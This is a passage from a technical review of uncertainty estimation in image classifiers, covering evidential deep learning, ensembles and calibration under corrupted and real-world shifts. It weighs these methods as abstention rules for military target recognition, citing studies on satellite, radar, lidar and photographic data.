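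$$D(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

where $B(\alpha)$ makes the total probability equal one. The class probabilities $\hat{p}_k$ and the uncertainty $u$ follow from the sum of the parameters, $S$:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Suppose an image yields evidence of 8 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The parameters are 9, 2 and 1, which sum to 12. The probabilities are then 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, and the uncertainty is 3/12, or 0.25.

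The formulas come from subjective logic, a version of probability theory that lets a person leave part of their belief uncommitted. In the example, 8/12 of the belief goes to tank and 1/12 to truck, and the remaining 3/12 is the uncertainty $u$. The method divides this remainder equally among the three classes, which raises tank from 0.67 to 0.75. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that subjective logic also allows unequal shares, according to how common each class is.

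| Evidence for tank, truck, bus | Probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 89, 19, 9 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, but the second has ten times the total $S$ and a tenth of the uncertainty. In the third row, the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, as it might be for a distant vehicle that could be a tank or a truck. The last row is the output the designers hope for when an input is unlike the training images. A softmax has no equivalent output, and it gives logits of 4, 1 and 0 the same probabilities as logits of −6, −9 and −10, whereas an evidential layer would give the first set an uncertainty of 0.375 and the second 1.

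High confidence implies low $u$, because every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1. With three classes, a confidence of 0.9 requires $S$ to be at least 20 and therefore $u$ to be at most 0.15. A weapon that holds fire when confidence is below 0.9 already does so on every image with $u$ above 0.15, so adding a threshold on $u$ changes something only if that threshold is below 0.15.

### How the network learns to produce evidence

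The training images come with labels, not with amounts of evidence, so the loss has to produce the evidence indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared error between the label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and average it over all possible draws. For one image this works out as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat{p}_k)^2 + \frac{\hat{p}_k(1-\hat{p}_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

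The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is the variance of the distribution, and it falls as the evidence grows.

On its own, this loss would let the network assign large amounts of evidence to wrong classes too, as long as the right class had more. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They remove the evidence for the true class and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the rest is from zero evidence. With evidence of 8 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for the third class, the penalty is 0.27 if the vehicle is a tank and 2.12 if it is a truck. The penalty's weight rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't settle on zero evidence for every class before it has learned anything.

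"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" opens its demonstrations by gradually rotating a handwritten digit 1. An ordinary network classifies it, with high probability, as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's uncertainty rises sharply after about 50 degrees. The paper also reports that the evidential network was better than the Bayesian networks tested at detecting unfamiliar images and more resistant to deliberately altered ones.

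Later versions of the method change both the loss and the function that produces the evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for example, describes a version that replaces the cut-off at zero with a smooth function and the squared error with a logarithmic loss. Sensoy and colleagues had tried that loss and rejected it because it produced excessive belief in particular classes. Two studies of "evidential deep learning" may therefore have tested rather different methods.

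### The attraction for military designers

An evidential network requires less computation than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout because it runs one network once per image. It also outputs a separate number for "I don't know", which appears to be what a rule for holding fire requires.

The military has been interested in evidential deep learning from the start. Lance Kaplan, one of its inventors, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and DAIS, a US-British defence research programme, later took up the method. The programme's summary for defence readers, *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, lists Cardiff University and the Army Research Laboratory as the organizations behind the work. It proposes using evidential networks in "numerous target classification systems" to alert decision makers when the operational environment has changed too much, so that people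 could rely on the system "only when it is reliable".

That promise holds only if uncertainty rises under every change that makes the network less accurate, and the evidence for it is limited. DAIS reports that evidential networks detected out-of-distribution samples in many applications and that accuracy rose when the system deferred the most uncertain cases. But the tests used simulated and academic data, and according to the same summary, suitable military data sets still had to be developed.

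### Why labels are not enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, object to the way evidential networks are trained. Ordinary probabilities can be learned from labels because labels reveal frequencies. If three quarters of the vehicles that look a certain way are tanks, a network that minimizes a proper scoring rule will move its predicted probability towards 0.75. The spread of the Dirichlet distribution can't be learned this way, because it describes what the network doesn't know, and the labels contain no record of that. The true probability for a given image is one fixed number, so nobody can collect a sample of different true probabilities and fit a distribution to them.

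They next argue that training on the averaged loss favours a distribution with no spread. This is because, as with ensembles, a convex loss such as the squared error is never higher for the average prediction than it is on average for the separate predictions. In the tank example, if we keep the probabilities at 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08 and the true class is tank, the loss without its penalty is 0.128 at $S=12$, 0.101 at $S=120$ and 0.098 at $S=1{,}200$. The network can therefore lower its loss by reporting more evidence, whether or not it has seen more.

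Bengs and colleagues illustrate the same thing with a coin. Minimizing the averaged loss puts full certainty on the observed share of heads, regardless of the number of tosses. Three heads in four tosses and 3,000 in 4,000 both give a probability of exactly 0.75, with no uncertainty. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would have a posterior standard deviation of 0.18 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

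The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls the distribution back towards a prior, which here is the state of zero evidence. This is legitimate, and with the logarithmic loss and the right weight it reproduces Bayesian inference. But someone has to choose the weight, and that choice determines how uncertain the network appears.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, examines whether a better loss could avoid the problem and concludes that there is practically no proper scoring rule for distributions over probabilities. The first two rows of the table illustrate why. Suppose nature drew the class probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution before drawing each label. Then 75% of the labels would be "tank" whether the parameters were 9, 2 and 1 or 90, 20 and 10. If a score compares the prediction with one label at a time,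 its average depends only on those percentages, so it can't favour the right spread over the wrong one.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) give the critics a standard for judging evidential networks. They take as their reference the spread of predictions for one image across many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly collected training set of the same size. This spread shows how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be collected, and an evidential network should match it.

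Jürgens and colleagues then examine two families of losses. The first applies the loss to the averaged prediction. Parameters of (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) then get the same score, so many solutions are equally good but differ in uncertainty, and chance during training determines which one the network reaches. The second averages the loss over the distribution, as in Sensoy and colleagues' method. The best solution then collapses to a single point unless a penalty is added, and even with a penalty there is always some weight at which the result departs from the reference. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty figures have only relative meaning, so they may rank one image as more doubtful than another, but a value of 0.25 can't be interpreted by itself.

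### A fixed amount of evidence

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly what a large group of evidential methods learn. Write $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty and $\eta(x)$ for the true class probabilities of image $x$. Their Theorem 5.1 proves that training pulls the network's distribution towards a fixed target:

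$$p^{\star}(\pi \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\pi)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,E_{y \sim \eta(x)}[\log p(y \mid \pi)]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is a possible set of class probabilities, $p(\pi)$ is the prior and $p(y \mid \pi)$ is the probability of label $y$ under $\pi$. For the logarithmic losses with a uniform prior, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$\alpha^{\star}_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

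Since the true probabilities sum to one, the total evidence is $1/\lambda$, which does not depend on the number of training images. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore sets the uncertainty for every familiar image before training starts.

With three classes and an image that could only be a tank, the ideal network would report the following.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Total evidence | Uncertainty $u$ | Confidence in "tank" |
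|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.998 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, a weapon with an abstention threshold of 0.9 would never fire, however many tanks it had trained on and however clear the picture. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it would fire on the same picture. A threshold on $u$ also depends on $\lambda$, so a designer who retrains with a different $\lambda$ has to set a new threshold on fresh data.

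The formula also shows where the coin example goes wrong. For a coin, Bayesian inference adds one unit of evidence per toss, which corresponds to a penalty weight of one divided by the number of tosses. Copying that rule for images doesn't help, because a network trained on 50,000 images would then report evidence of 50,000 for every familiar image, whether its kind made up half the training set or only a handful of pictures. If trained perfectly under this rule, a network that had seen 20 images of a tank under camouflage netting and 10,000 of a tank in the open would assign both the same evidence.

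The theorem describes the best possible solution, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach it, and real training may end at a different one. The simple formula holds for the logarithmic losses. The squared error also has a fixed target, but no simple expression for it. Shen and colleagues also write Sensoy and colleagues' penalty as if it applied to all the evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the true class. With the original penalty, nothing in the loss limits the evidence for an image whose class is never in doubt, so the figure of $1/\lambda$ doesn't carry over to the 2018 method. This is hardly an improvement, since the evidence still doesn't reflect the number of examples.

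Shen and colleagues also find an error in two of the 2022 proofs by Bengs and colleagues, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the result about penalties that are too weak fails. The other result holds in a stronger form, because the new theorem shows that under any fixed positive penalty weight the uncertainty never vanishes, even with infinite data. Shen and colleagues also argue that the 2023 result about scoring rules doesn't apply when a designer can construct a target distribution and train the network to match it directly.

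They then tested the theory on photographs by training several evidential models on growing shares of the data and measuring the mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Accuracy on the test images rose with more data, but the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, although by the standard definition it should fall. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty changed with $\lambda$, although by the standard definition it should depend only on the images.

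### A detector of unfamiliar images

If the uncertainty figure is so poorly founded, the good results that Sensoy and others report need another explanation. Shen and colleagues attribute them to the method's resemblance to another kind of out-of-distribution detector, published in 2020, which trains a network to make the sum of its exponentiated outputs large for familiar images and small for unfamiliar ones. Evidential training likewise pushes the total $S$ up to a fixed high value on the training images. On anything else $S$ may be lower, and a threshold on it then separates the two groups without any theory of belief. When Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error on the logarithms of the parameters, detection was about as good.

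Two of their results fit this reading. Detection improved each time they reduced $\lambda$, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, because this raises the target for familiar images and leaves more room for a gap. Also, the loss in most versions does not involve unfamiliar images, so whether the gap appears depends on how the network behaves away from its training data. One of these versions, Belief Matching, failed to separate regions with data from those without in a simple two-dimensional problem, but was among the best methods on photographs.

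The previous section's argument about scaled inputs also applies here. When the outputs double from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, the evidence doubles too, and the uncertainty falls from 0.375 to 0.23.

How well detection works varies greatly with the task. Shen and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They trained Sensoy and colleagues' method on small photographs in 10 classes and then on similar photographs in 100 classes.

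| Unfamiliar images | Trained on 10 classes | Trained on 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 96% | 69% |
| Pictures of clothes | 90% | 75% |
| Other photographs | 86% | 74% |
| Blurred, scrambled or contrast-altered copies of the test images | 99% | about 50% |

The test in the last row is the closest to a change of weather or sensor, and its results are the most worrying. Using the uncertainty to identify damaged images worked almost without error with 10 classes, but no better than chance with 100. These results come from civilian photographs of 32 by 32 pixels and prove nothing about thermal images of vehicles, but they show that a good result on one task is a poor predictor of results on another.

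A defender can still argue that the meaning of the uncertainty value doesn't matter if a rule only has to withhold a decision on unusual images. Shen and colleagues accept this and regard evidential methods as efficient tools for detecting out-of-distribution data. The defence fails only when someone reads the value as an error rate or assumes that a low value means the network has seen enough examples.

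### Repairs and variants

Several variants are designed to assign less evidence to inputs that are unlike the training data. Some add unfamiliar images to the training set and train the network to give them no evidence. This requires the designer to guess what unfamiliar images will look like. Shen and colleagues found that the results also depended on the layers that normalize the network's internal values.

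Another group of methods, including Posterior Network, estimates how densely the training data lie around each image and derives the evidence from that. The idea is sound, but these methods estimate density in the network's compressed description of the image, not in the image itself. In one test, Shen and colleagues found that unfamiliar images ended up in the same high-density region as familiar ones. A related method, the Natural Posterior Network, gave house numbers higher uncertainty, measured by mutual information, than familiar photographs only 18% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

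Shen and colleagues argue that all these problems arise because the methods train one network and ignore that another sample of data would have produced a different one. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, accounts for that variation. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training images, and train an ordinary network on each. Then they train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of the 100 networks' predictions. That spread approximates the reference that Jürgens and colleagues proposed, and it gives the evidential network a target that the labels alone could not supply.

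The distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew. Its detection scores with 10 classes were between 90% and 98%, and it ranked at or near the top both at detection and at identifying its own mistakes. Distilling an ordinary ensemble, an older idea, also did well. The distilled network requires training 100 extra networks, and results improved as that number grew. But this training happens before deployment, and the weapon still carries one network and runs it once per image.

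Distillation still depends on familiar data, however, because the single network learns how much the 100 networks disagree only on the training images. On snow-covered ground that none of the images show, the 100 might disagree strongly, and the distilled network would have to extrapolate that disagreement, whereas a real ensemble would at least compute it.

*Evidential Uncertainty Sets in Deep Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the evidence to build a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to size these sets so that they contain the true class in, for example, 95% of cases. A weapon could then hold fire unless the set contained only one class. The 95% guarantee holds even if the evidence doesn't faithfully measure anything, so the critics' objection doesn't affect it. But the guarantee no longer holds under shift, because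 it requires new images to come from the same source as the held-out ones.

### A comparison on automotive radar

*Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compares an evidential network with an ensemble of three networks on a task closer to target recognition than classifying photographs is. The networks take a small block of car-radar data, classify it as containing no vehicle, one or two, and estimate the direction of each vehicle. All the data are simulated. To estimate these angles, the evidential network uses a method for continuous quantities that is related to the Dirichlet method.

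The ensemble was more accurate in familiar conditions. It placed 87% of single vehicles within five degrees of their true direction, compared with 68% for the evidential network. With two vehicles, the figures were 80% and 74%. The evidential method itself may not explain the whole gap, because the ensemble's members use a distribution designed for angles, while the evidential network treats an angle as a point on a straight line.

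Under shift, the ranking seems to reverse, with the evidential network ahead of the ensemble. Kulkarni and Reddy moved the vehicles to 80 metres, just beyond the 75-metre limit of the training data, and then replaced some of the radar's 16 receiving channels with noise. The evidential network scored 0.974 to 0.991 at separating damaged signals from undamaged ones, where 1 is perfect, and the ensemble scored 0.941 to 0.959. The ranking also reversed on a combined measure of error and uncertainty, averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better. In familiar conditions, the ensemble scored 9.2 degrees and the evidential network 17.9. On signals with added noise and distortion, the ensemble scored 37.3 degrees and the evidential network 33.5.

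Both results rest on the same formula, and it undermines them. For each pair of vehicles, Kulkarni and Reddy compute

$$\text{risk} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(|\theta_i - \text{gt}_i|^2 + \sigma_i^2\right)}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the estimated direction, $\text{gt}_i$ the true one and $\sigma_i$ the network's stated uncertainty. A radar in use doesn't know the true direction, so it could not compute this score or set a threshold on it. The formula also counts uncertainty as a fault. The ensemble's stated uncertainty rose to as much as 80 degrees on the worst signals, which is the warning an operator would want, and it made the ensemble's score worse. A fair test of either method as a trigger for abstention would rank the signals by $\sigma_i$ alone and then count the errors among those that the system accepted.

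## Experiments with controlled image corruption

Kulkarni and Reddy created a shift by deliberately corrupting radar signals, and many researchers do the same with images. They take labeled test images, digitally add fog, snow, blur or noise, and run a network on both the clean and the altered copies. A truck in artificial fog is still a truck, so researchers can reuse the original labels. Nothing else in the image changes, so any difference in the network's outputs comes from the corruption.

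Most of these experiments use a collection of corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists 15 of them in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital damage such as low contrast or heavy compression. Each comes in five strengths.

The researchers measure accuracy and calibration at each corruption strength. Corruption almost always lowers accuracy, and an abstention threshold works only if confidence falls too. If they use temperature scaling, they fit the temperature only on clean images, because an engineer who calibrates a weapon in summer has no labelled images of the coming winter.

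### Photographs and advertising data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues used this design to compare temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles and several other methods. They tested a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a 20-layer network on small photographs in 10 classes. They applied 16 corruptions at five strengths, producing 80 altered copies of each test set. Each ensemble had ten members, and for dropout they averaged 128 runs per image.

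The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 copies.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Small photographs, median | Small photographs, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

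All three methods reduced the error, but temperature scaling helped least where the error was highest. On the small photographs, it cut the median error by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the ensemble cut both the median and the upper quartile by about two thirds.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a ten-member ensemble does better because it has ten times as many weights as one network. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. They also found that five members gave most of the benefit, which matters for a weapon with little computing power.

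Dropout does better in the table than on other measures. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the plain network's did, but its probabilities were worse overall. On ImageNet its median Brier score (lower is better) was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the plain network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

Temperature scaling can also make uncertainty estimates worse, as it did on the advertising data. The task was to predict whether a person would click on an advertisement, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. Ovadia and colleagues replaced the categorical values at random, with a higher probability for a stronger shift. Temperature scaling raised the network's upper-quartile ECE from 0.135 to 0.149 and also worsened the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood.

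A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so it would have helped an overconfident network. The network was therefore probably slightly underconfident on the original data, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and scaling raised confidence, which the shift then made too high. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which would have prevented scaling from raising confidence.

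On the advertising data, the ensemble's upper-quartile ECE (0.141) was also slightly worse than the plain network's, although its Brier score and negative log-likelihood were better. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantee for averaging doesn't cover ECE. Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.116.

Even with an ensemble, a high confidence threshold doesn't reliably screen out inputs from classes the networks weren't trained on. In a further test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognize DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. The ensemble did best, but less than 65% of its answers at a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

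*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on small photographs with an 18-layer network, using only the strongest corruption. A single network's accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, and its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323. ECE reached 0.251 with dropout and 0.206 with a deep ensemble. The three methods ranked in the same order as in 2019, but the ensemble classified only 57.5% of the images correctly. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.78.

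### Satellite and aerial images

Many recent systems use an encoder, a large network that somebody else has already trained on a huge collection of images, instead of training a whole network for each task. The encoder turns each new image into a list of numbers. The engineer leaves the encoder frozen and trains only a small final layer, the head, to turn those numbers into classes. This takes little computation and few labelled images, which makes it attractive for military use.

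*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen encoders on four sets of satellite and aerial images. Eight were trained on Earth-observation images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The corruptions were clouds with their shadows, sensor noise, and motion blur from a moving platform. On clean images, the two trained groups were about equally accurate and well calibrated.

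| Condition | Mean accuracy, all 16 | ECE, Earth-observation encoders | ECE, general-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, strength 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, strength 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, strength 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, strength 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Nearly all the encoders became overconfident, and abstaining on the least confident tenth of the images gradually stopped improving accuracy. The encoders with more relevant training, which someone choosing an encoder for a reconnaissance drone would probably have preferred, were worse calibrated under every corruption at every strength.

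Lehmann and colleagues looked for a reason by comparing each encoder's outputs for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. The similarity between these outputs, with a maximum of 1, was about 0.82 for the Earth-observation encoders and about 0.61 for those trained on photographs. They hypothesize that if the encoder's output barely changes when a cloud covers the scene, the head receives almost the same input as before and gives almost the same confidence. However, the output of one Earth-observation encoder, Panopticon, also changed little, yet it produced the fewest overconfident errors of this kind. The two groups also differ in size and design as well as in training images.

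At cloud strength 3, temperature scaling slightly raised the average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the Earth-observation encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose encoders. The effect varied between individual encoders. Scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, an Earth-observation encoder, by 0.066 and raised that of Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, by 0.069. Swin-Tiny had been the best calibrated encoder at this cloud strength before scaling, so scaling may have removed a useful tendency towards lower confidence, as it did in the advertising network.

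Tests on clean images were also a poor basis for choosing an encoder. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between the calibration rankings on clean images and those at cloud strength 3. The two rankings put about 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders in the same order, compared with 60 expected by chance. Accuracy rankings were somewhat more consistent, with a correlation of 0.39. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement declined with strength for all three corruptions.

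The calibration rankings at cloud strengths 3 and 5 had a correlation of 0.72. Rankings under moderate cloud therefore predict rankings under heavy cloud fairly well, and a buyer would learn more from a test under moderate cloud than from another round of tests in clear weather.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear head with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that keeps a distribution over possible functions instead of fitting one. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, with similar accuracy. But on clean images it raised the ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108. If that calibration error is underconfidence, which seems likely, a weapon with such a head would hold fire too often in good weather. The method was also hard to fit, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

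### Why ensembles helped in only one of the two studies

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles, which clearly performed best in 2019, cannot counteract the loss of calibration. At cloud strength 3, ensembles lowered the average ECE by about 0.04, from 0.40, for the Earth-observation encoders and by less than 0.01 for the general-purpose encoders. At strength 5, the ensemble made Prithvi's calibration worse.

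The two studies used "ensemble" to mean different things. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks, each of which learned its own representation of images. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear heads on one frozen encoder. If a cloud makes the encoder represent a harbour as it would normally represent a forest, all five heads receive the same misleading input, so there is no reason for their predictions to differ.

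The heads can also differ only slightly on clean images. The loss of a linear head is convex, and with a penalty on large weights it has a single minimum, so every head would reach the same weights if trained to convergence, whatever its random initialization. Complete networks can end up in separate basins of the loss.

Other experiments support this explanation. Ovadia and colleagues tested dropout applied only before the last layer, and its upper-quartile ECE on the small photographs was 0.292, no better than the plain network's 0.288. Zamyatin and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights and differ only in how they scale its rows and columns. Under the strongest corruption, its ECE was 0.308, close to the single network's 0.323, and its members disagreed far less than those of a real ensemble (0.008 against 0.176). Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's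 inventors reported better results with larger networks trained for longer. Fine-tuning the whole encoder may not solve the problem either. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that members that start from the same pretrained model tend to settle in the same loss basin.

This evidence is indirect. A direct test would require training several complete encoders on satellite images and evaluating them on corrupted versions of the same test set. *Beyond Accuracy* also used different training algorithms for the single head and the ensemble's heads, which may explain some of the measured change. Still, buyers of a target-recognition system with an "ensemble" should ask whether its members share an encoder.

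The best method can depend on the network, even among methods that change more than the head. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares dropout with ensembles on heart-sound recordings with four kinds of added noise. The ensemble had the lower average ECE on one network (0.314 against 0.328 for dropout), and dropout had the lower average on the other (0.210 against 0.222 for the ensemble). Both rankings held across all types and strengths of noise tested. Average ECE differed by about 0.1 between the networks, several times the difference between the methods.

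### Training on corrupted images

Designers who expect snow can add artificial snow to the training images. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests this approach on traffic signs. With AugMix, a general method that trains on mixtures of randomly altered images, accuracy fell to about 55% under the strongest snow and the ECE rose to 32%. Two methods that trained on strong artificial snow kept an accuracy of 76%, but their ECE was still about 20%, which is large for networks trained on the same corruption used in the test.

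How heavy the training snow should be depends on the weather expected in use. Networks trained on moderate snow were better calibrated in light snow than those trained on heavy snow, with an ECE of 3.6% against 4.1% in one comparison, but training on heavy snow gave higher accuracy in heavy snow.

*COD10K-C* (2026) covers the outlining of camouflaged objects, a task of obvious military interest. SINet-v2 was the best calibrated model on clean images, with an ECE of 0.024, but its ECE rose to 0.039 under corruption. RobustCODLite, which has an additional output for uncertainty, rose from 0.029 to 0.035, so it was better calibrated than SINet-v2 on corrupted images. These errors are small compared with those for satellite images, probably because they are averaged over all the pixels of an image, most of which are easy background. Under the strongest motion blur, SINet-v2 scored only 0.439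 for the overlap between its outlines and the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

### Infrared and lidar

Corruption tests are newer for infrared cameras, which weapons often rely on. *WiSE-OD* (2025) introduces two benchmarks for detecting objects in infrared images, one from surveillance cameras and one from a camera on a car. They measure how well detection works under corruptions such as noise and blur, not calibration. These corruptions come from work on ordinary photographs and don't imitate thermal crossover, the time of day when a vehicle and the ground behind it reach the same temperature and the vehicle fades from the image.

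Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of a picture, so a program has to corrupt its data differently. *ResLPR* (2025) describes the usual approach. Simulated fog weakens the returns from distant objects and adds a dense cluster of false points near the sensor. For snow and rain, the program scatters simulated particles through the air, at a density that depends on the snowfall or rainfall rate, and calculates which laser beams they block or weaken.

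Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calib3D*, examined the calibration of 28 lidar models on ten data sets, two of which contain artificial corruptions. They found that the models were less accurate on distant points but hardly less confident. Their remedy is a temperature that grows with distance. For a point at distance $d$, it divides the logits by

$$T\,(k_1 d + k_2), \qquad k_1 > 0$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fitted numbers and $T$ is higher for points about which the model is already unsure. Ordinary temperature scaling can't react to new conditions, but this version reacts to one condition that the sensor measures. A weapon could in principle do the same with range or sensor settings, provided that its designers had labelled data from across the whole span of values.

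### What artificial corruption cannot show

A bad result under artificial corruption is stronger evidence than a good one. If a method is overconfident in simulated fog, there is little reason to trust it in real fog, but a good result in simulated fog is only evidence that the method works in the simulation.

Simulated weather can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on recordings of real snowfall in Michigan and Canada, and found that the detectors became better at finding cars as the snow became heavier. Filtering out the falling flakes raised scores on the Michigan data by an average of 6.7%, so the flakes did impair detection. But the upward trend remained, because cars in heavy snow returned more laser points. Snow on a car makes it bigger and scatters light back to the sensor, where smooth paint would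 reflect it away. Simulations usually include only the snow in the air, so they omit these changes to the cars. The study measured detection, not calibration, and its recordings can't fully separate the effect of snowfall from that of other conditions that change with it.

The five corruption strengths have no fixed physical meaning. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the density of their clouds to each data set, and a blur of 21 pixels covers a different distance on the ground for each sensor, so nobody can convert "strength 3" into metres of visibility and write it into a weapon's operating limits. The upper quartile of 0.053 for ensembles on ImageNet also depends on which corruptions the researchers chose. The weather in a theatre of war doesn't follow that selection, so the figure does not mean that calibration will be at least that good on three days out of four.

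At the highest corruption strengths, the image may no longer contain enough information to classify it. Lehmann and colleagues' heaviest cloud covers the whole scene, so a human analyst might not recognize it either. In such cases, accuracy near chance doesn't indicate a flaw in the network, and the only fair test is whether its confidence falls to the same level. For infrared images from the car camera, *WiSE-OD* recommends using only the two lowest strengths.

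Corruption also leaves the scene unchanged, so the corrupted test set contains the same vehicles in the same places and proportions as the clean one. Testing on it therefore can't show what happens when tanks become rare, when an unknown type of vehicle appears, or when snow arrives together with whitewashed vehicles, bare trees and low sun, as it would in a real winter campaign.

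## Tests on real changes of weather, terrain, place and sensor

A real winter changes the light, the ground and the traffic as well as the weather. To test a network on such changes, researchers need images recorded in another season, in another place or with another sensor. These images have no matching clean copies, so it is often unclear which change made the network perform worse.

### Eight tasks in photography and medicine

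Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. In each of their eight tasks, they trained and calibrated models on familiar data, then tested them on new data.

| Task | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another type of image from the first |
| Disease in chest X-rays | One collection | Another collection, with other scanners, patients and disease rates |
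| Diabetic eye disease | Images from the US | Images from India and France, taken with other equipment |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals, which stain tissue differently |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Known camera sites | New sites |
| Objects in photographs (two tasks, with 17 and 30 classes) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Objects in 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

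They trained six network designs from random starting weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models per task. Foundation models are large pretrained networks, like the encoders in the satellite tests, and fine-tuning continues their training on the task's images.

The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on the new data than the networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method Roschewitz and colleagues applied. Size does not explain the difference, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and the same design was better calibrated when it started from pretrained weights. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues drew the members at random from a pool of different designs, so they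 probably disagreed more than the members of an ordinary ensemble, which share one design.

The most effective remedy for single networks was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used to fit the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture for every ten real images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on new data in all the tasks, even for mammograms.

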